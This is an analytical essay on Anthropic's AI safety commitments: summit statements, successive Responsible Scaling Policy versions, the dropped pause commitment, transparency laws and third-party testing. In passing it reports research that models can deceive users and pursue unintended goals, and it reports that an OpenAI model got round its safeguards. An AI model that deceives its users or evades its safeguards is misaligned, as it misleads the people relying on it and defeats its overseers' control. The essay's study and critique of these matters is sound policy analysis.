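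A harder problem for Amodei is that a lead in AI can give democracies time for precautions but does not guarantee that they will want to take them. Vance spoke for the government of the country with the strongest AI industry in the world. The G7's leaders, all from democracies, later issued a statement on AI that, as Lawfare pointed out, left out biological threats and focused mainly on power grids and on people missing out on the technology.

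### Catastrophic risks and enforced transparency

The statement's security section was the closest to what Anthropic had said at Bletchley and Seoul. Amodei named two dangers: terrorists and other non-state groups using AI to make CBRN weapons, and powerful AI systems acting on their own. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts had published just before the summit, and Anthropic's own research, which had found that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals even when their training looks harmless.

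Amodei then asked governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and to help measure global security risks, with outside evaluators taking part. This went beyond the Seoul commitments, which no one had the power to enforce.

Others also called Paris a missed opportunity but disagreed with Amodei about what it had missed. Tasioulas and his co-authors welcomed the turn away from the "AI safety" rhetoric of existential threats and towards human rights, inclusion and the future of work, but were disappointed that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. Müller and Spielkamp wrote *AI Action Summit in Paris* for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit they direct. They opposed spending billions on ever larger general-purpose models, which Anthropic builds, and wanted governments to confront AI's use of energy and water and the concentration of power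 in a few companies. Amodei's statement did not mention either issue, though in his 2026 essay he conceded that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to companies or to governments.

Vance made a more pointed objection, which Tasioulas and colleagues thought was worth considering. He argued that large companies that ask for safety regulation often stand to gain from it, because they can comply more easily than new competitors. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a transparency law, since it had already published a policy and the law would require its rivals to do the same. But publishing a policy costs little, and a law that applied only to large developers would hardly shut start-ups out of the market. The objection is stronger against the mandatory testing that Amodei later proposed.

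Legislators met much of the first request within about a year. California passed SB 53, which includes fines for violations, New York passed a transparency law called the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in early 2026 with SB 315. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported all three. He wanted transparency laws to require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, so that evidence about the risks could guide stricter laws later. In Europe, the AI Act is binding, but developers can choose whether to sign the associated code of practice, which calls for a framework. Anthropic also wanted a U.S. federal standard, which Congress has not passed.

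None of these rules came out of a summit, and they apply to Anthropic's own promises only to a limited extent. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic still calls the RSP its "voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond the law or differ from it. California's fines therefore probably apply to the compliance document. Anthropic can still withdraw promises it makes only in the RSP, as the February 2026 rewrite showed.

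The request for outside measurement made less progress. Anthropic lists the British and American government institutes and METR among the organisations that have tested its models, but it describes this work as collaboration. In June 2026 Amodei was still asking the United States to require third-party testing.

### Measuring the effect on jobs

Amodei's third subject was the economy. He wrote that AI might bring "the largest change to the global labor market in human history", and that the first step was to monitor its economic effects. That week Anthropic had released the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses conversations with Claude to track what kinds of work people use Claude for, and whether it helps them with a task or does the task for them. Amodei wanted governments, with their much larger resources, to do similar monitoring and eventually to make policy so that everyone shared in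 the gains.

Amodei was a little unfair to the summit on this point. The declaration's signatories had recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, training and working conditions. They set no budget or deadline, but such a network would do the kind of monitoring he wanted.

The Index is limited because it only shows how people use one company's product. It can show that programmers hand over more of their work to Claude, but not whether employers then hire fewer programmers. Amodei acknowledged in 2026 that governments have kinds of data that Anthropic lacks. By July 2026, the company had published six editions of the Index and committed $200 million to a fund for research on economic policies.

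### The next summit, in New Delhi

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, and Amodei's statement does not appear to have influenced the organisers. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes an event that was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and that moved further from safety and towards spreading AI around the world. Nolan reported that 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, backed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration. The American technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in his speech that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

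Anthropic did sign something this time. It joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and several Indian developers, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit. The voluntary commitments contain two promises:

- to study how people really use AI and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027
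- to improve the testing of models across different languages, cultures and local uses

The first commitment is close to what Anthropic was already doing with its Economic Index, so it required little of the company, though it may have required more of others. Its deadline makes it easier to check than most summit language, but a company could meet it with a report that contains very little detail. The second commitment is open-ended. Anthropic said in New Delhi that it was already working with Indian organisations to test Claude in regional languages on subjects such as farming and law.

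Neither promise deals with catastrophic risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but the official outcome included neither. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. The declaration did call secure and trustworthy AI "foundational", and Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the safety report. But of the three subjects Amodei had wanted at the top of the agenda, only the economic one led to a company pledge.

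Amodei's own speech, on 19 February, was much gentler than his Paris statement. He again listed autonomous behaviour, misuse and economic displacement as his main concerns. He called India the world's largest democracy and offered to work with it on testing models for safety and security risks. He said he was excited to join the new commitments and did not mention chips, export controls or the missing security agenda. Business interests may help to explain the tone. Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru, and India was its second-largest market, with about 5.8% of Claude's use, as Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In a June interview transcribed in The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'* (2026), Amodei was asked why he and OpenAI's Sam Altman had not held hands on stage. He criticised the summit as "extremely disorganised",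 a fault he found in international summits generally.

### From transparency to mandatory testing

By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that his main request in Paris, for transparency, was out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month, he explained why Anthropic had originally settled for it. As in his Bletchley speech, he argued that nobody had yet known how to test for AI's dangers, so laws written too early could have forced companies into pointless work while missing the real dangers. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort.

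Evidence that the risks had arrived changed his mind, and he wrote that "it is time to go beyond transparency". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from autonomous AI might come shortly after.

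He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, as his model. Anthropic's proposal would require a qualified third party to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government licenses and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and promptly report safety incidents.

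Amodei anticipated the worry that officials might abuse such a power. He would limit it to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also repeated the standard argument that regulators often know too little to weigh complicated trade-offs, which is a reason to leave the testing to specialists. He left open whether enough competent and independent testers exist. That matters because Anthropic had told the British government in 2023 that robust evaluations were very hard to build.

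The Seoul commitments let each company decide whether a model's remaining risk is tolerable. The proposal would take that decision away from the company by having an outsider test the model and letting the government overrule the developer. But the proposal is narrower in scope, because the power Amodei described covers only deployment, while the Seoul promise to stop covers development as well as release. A company could keep using a blocked model internally, including to build its successor, unless another rule prevented it.

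He accepted that stricter measures might be needed, "perhaps relatively soon", if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes. He looked to his proposed coalition of democracies for the international work, including compatible safety standards and shared testing methods. The essay does not mention the AI summits.

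## How Anthropic's promises have fared since

At Bletchley, Anthropic joined a discussion that favoured outside testing of models before release. It also promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, and to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It has since given governments early access to some of its models, but apparently not all. It dropped the promise about ASL-4 less than two months before it activated ASL-3, and it abandoned its promise to pause in February 2026.

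### Testing before release

In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the large developers had not yet let the British institute test unreleased models. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Two months later, the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version before Anthropic released it that October.

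The later record is harder to follow because Anthropic's Transparency Hub doesn't show which models each institute examined or whether the testing finished before release. ITPro's report about Mythos 5.1 suggests that Anthropic released at least one recent model without British testing, which the Bletchley text did not forbid.

In autumn 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to more intrusive scrutiny by embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Work with them had begun by the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Meanwhile, METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using a private version of the company's risk report and other unpublished data. A study like this can cover models used internally, which a test tied to a public release may miss.

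But Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk. Readers have a second opinion on Anthropic's account, but they can't check much of the evidence behind that opinion.

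### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic has published eight new versions of the RSP since the Bletchley summit. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a changelog.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | ASLs now name sets of safeguards, not types of model; fixed tests give way to a broader case that a model is far enough from a threshold |
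| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance; adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the group of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Revises the threshold for AI that automates AI research; says Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't list |
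| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; limits who inside Anthropic must receive fully unredacted risk reports |

Version 2.0 loosened several of the details Amodei had presented at Bletchley. A model that could copy itself and survive without help now triggered more testing instead of ASL-3, because Anthropic had decided that such abilities didn't need the stricter safeguards. The policy also dropped the sixfold safety margin, because the company thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure, and extended the testing interval from three months to six. But it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

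Version 2.1 removed the ASL-4 promise. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so defining a whole level in advance added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its full list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

The deadline for the old promise would have come soon afterwards. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them. It called the step precautionary and provisional; it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model needed the safeguards. These included classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights. The RSP worked here much as Amodei had described it in 2023.

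The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete. Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4, and the main page listing changes to the policy did not mention that it had dropped its promise to do so first, though a marked-up PDF linked from that page did. A spokesperson first replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and later that the current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this, but pointed out that the original promise also covered the "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was approaching those thresholds.

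Lovely was right about the substance. A threshold identifies a capability to worry about, but without a test nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. In February 2026 Anthropic described its higher ASLs as "largely undefined". The charge of secrecy is weaker, because Anthropic recorded the change and the reason for it in the policy's changelog. Anthropic also did not break the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4, since the board had approved the new version in time. But it may have missed the stricter of the two original deadlines. If the model first triggered the ASL-3 tests during training before 31 March, the ASL-4 evaluations were already due when Anthropic withdrew the promise to write them.

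### The pause commitment and version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the RSP a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped this language.

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused loses influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

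The company's February announcement added two practical reasons. First, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, no single company might be able to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. RAND, an American research institute, describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply with it, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

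These reasons support different changes to the policy. Ambiguous tests are a reason to rewrite the thresholds, but only the argument about competitors is a reason to carry on after a model has crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. That argument depended on a forecast.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better for these models, and expects to meet the industry standard too. The two differ more once AI can dramatically accelerate research. The industry recommendations then call for security that could probably withstand theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep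 central records of its AI development and search them for threats, examine its models' alignment, and report on progress.

Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the missing promise. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months. It sets out the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. The policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and redactions have removed important evidence.

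Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company has met at least one of them early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, aimed at matching or beating the participants in its bug bounty programme.

Appendix A of the policy keeps some obligations that depend on competitors:

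- If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
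- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The most likely situation falls between the first two cases, with several companies close together and at least one careless or secretive. Anthropic then has no obligation to delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

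### Arguments over the rewrite

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they came to view the policy more favourably after reading it more closely. They disliked the loss of the pause commitment, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also argued that a pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it was costly, and that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would not have the same effect. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep.

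They also accepted a point made by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The new policy reduces that incentive, but it leaves Anthropic to set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, published that June, partly met this criticism.

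In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats trust as the main issue. He thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but still holds that it broke them, and that people had relied on them when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them. He also quotes one employee, Evan Hubinger, who dismissed a sceptic by replying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

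Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause. The first RSP made a narrow exception for cases where a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened it, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund concluded that the pause commitment had always been conditional. Mowshowitz replied that the clause read like an emergency exit, whereas Anthropic was now prepared to cross a threshold first. His distinction holds because a company that loosens its rules after a rival has created a danger adds less to that danger than a company that creates it.

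### The AI research threshold and the delay of November 2026

Under the new policy, Anthropic counts the AI research threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones, according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

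Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

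Under the previous RSP, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, even at the lower of its two AI research thresholds. Version 3.4 sets out the plan of projects and reports described above. According to the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

On 18 November, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. The signatories included both safety researchers and critics who want faster AI development, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

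Twelve days later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to improve their alignment and the security of their weights. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

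The delay weakens the claim that a company cannot afford to stop alone. In June, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that a pause by a single lab would mainly change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown needed several labs in several countries able to check on each other. Five months later, Anthropic accepted a delay that Amodei called "very substantial", and its shares rose about 7%. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round its safeguards, so Anthropic wasn't entirely alone. A six-week delay also costs far less than an open-ended pause. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and this delay seems too short to settle the matter.

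### Version 3.4 and Seoul commitment IV

A voluntary delay is different from an obligation to stop, and at Seoul Anthropic accepted an obligation. Whether the rewritten RSP still honours it depends on the wording of the two texts. The case for a breach runs as follows:

1. Under commitments II and IV, a company must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, and must not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below them.
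2. The RSP's industry-wide recommendations describe the safeguards needed to keep the risk below such a level.
3. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".
4. Its policy therefore allows it to develop or deploy a model when commitment IV would require it to stop.

The first premise is a fair summary of the text, but Anthropic published its changes and its reasons, as the Seoul clause on revisions requires. If that clause covers even Commitment IV, the promise to stop, the case fails. But the commitment would then be nearly worthless, since any company could cancel it by publishing a change and its reasons. If the clause is read more narrowly, Anthropic would still have to stop.

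The second premise is the weakest. Anthropic says its recommendations would keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", and a risk can be higher than that and still be tolerable. Because companies choose their own thresholds, Anthropic could set the intolerable level above the level of risk its recommendations would allow. It could even define the intolerable level by marginal risk, since the Seoul text allows "other relevant risk factors". But version 3.4 sets no such level. Under it, Anthropic judges case by case whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so outsiders have no fixed threshold to check. If the recommendations are not Anthropic's Seoul thresholds, the RSP is instead hard to reconcile with commitment II.

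Anthropic's words establish the third premise, and another passage in the policy strengthens it. That passage sets out what a Risk Report must contain if Anthropic finds that the industry is imposing a high absolute level of risk but decides to go ahead anyway, partly because its own contribution is small. The RSP that Anthropic presented at Bletchley ruled out this kind of reasoning, and Commitment IV has no exception for it.

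When Anthropic signed at Seoul, its RSP already contained an exception, which governments could have read. But that exception was for an extreme emergency, and Anthropic added the broader version five months after signing. The earlier exception doesn't justify the policy, because a company cannot amend a joint commitment by editing its own policy.

Anthropic's remaining defence is that the situation has not arisen. This is a good answer to a charge that it has released a model it should have withheld. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, which supports the defence, as does the November delay. However, commitment IV also requires a company to set out in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, including a process for continuing only if the remaining risk is tolerable. A company can fail to do that before any dangerous model exists. The RSP falls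 short of this requirement on the more natural reading of both texts, although there is no good evidence that Anthropic has developed or deployed a model in breach of the commitment.

The Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic's document for meeting SB 53 and other laws, might fill the gap, because the Seoul text does not require a company to put everything in one policy. The framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which the RSP's current thresholds do not. Anthropic's summary describes a tiered system for judging how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and the tiers could serve as thresholds under commitment II. The summary also mentions mitigations, security for model weights and responses to incidents, but not a duty to halt development or deployment, which commitment IV would need.

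Anthropic has not renounced the Seoul commitments. In July 2026, five months after the rewrite, its Transparency Hub still listed them beside the RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework, as commitments it was "meeting and working towards".
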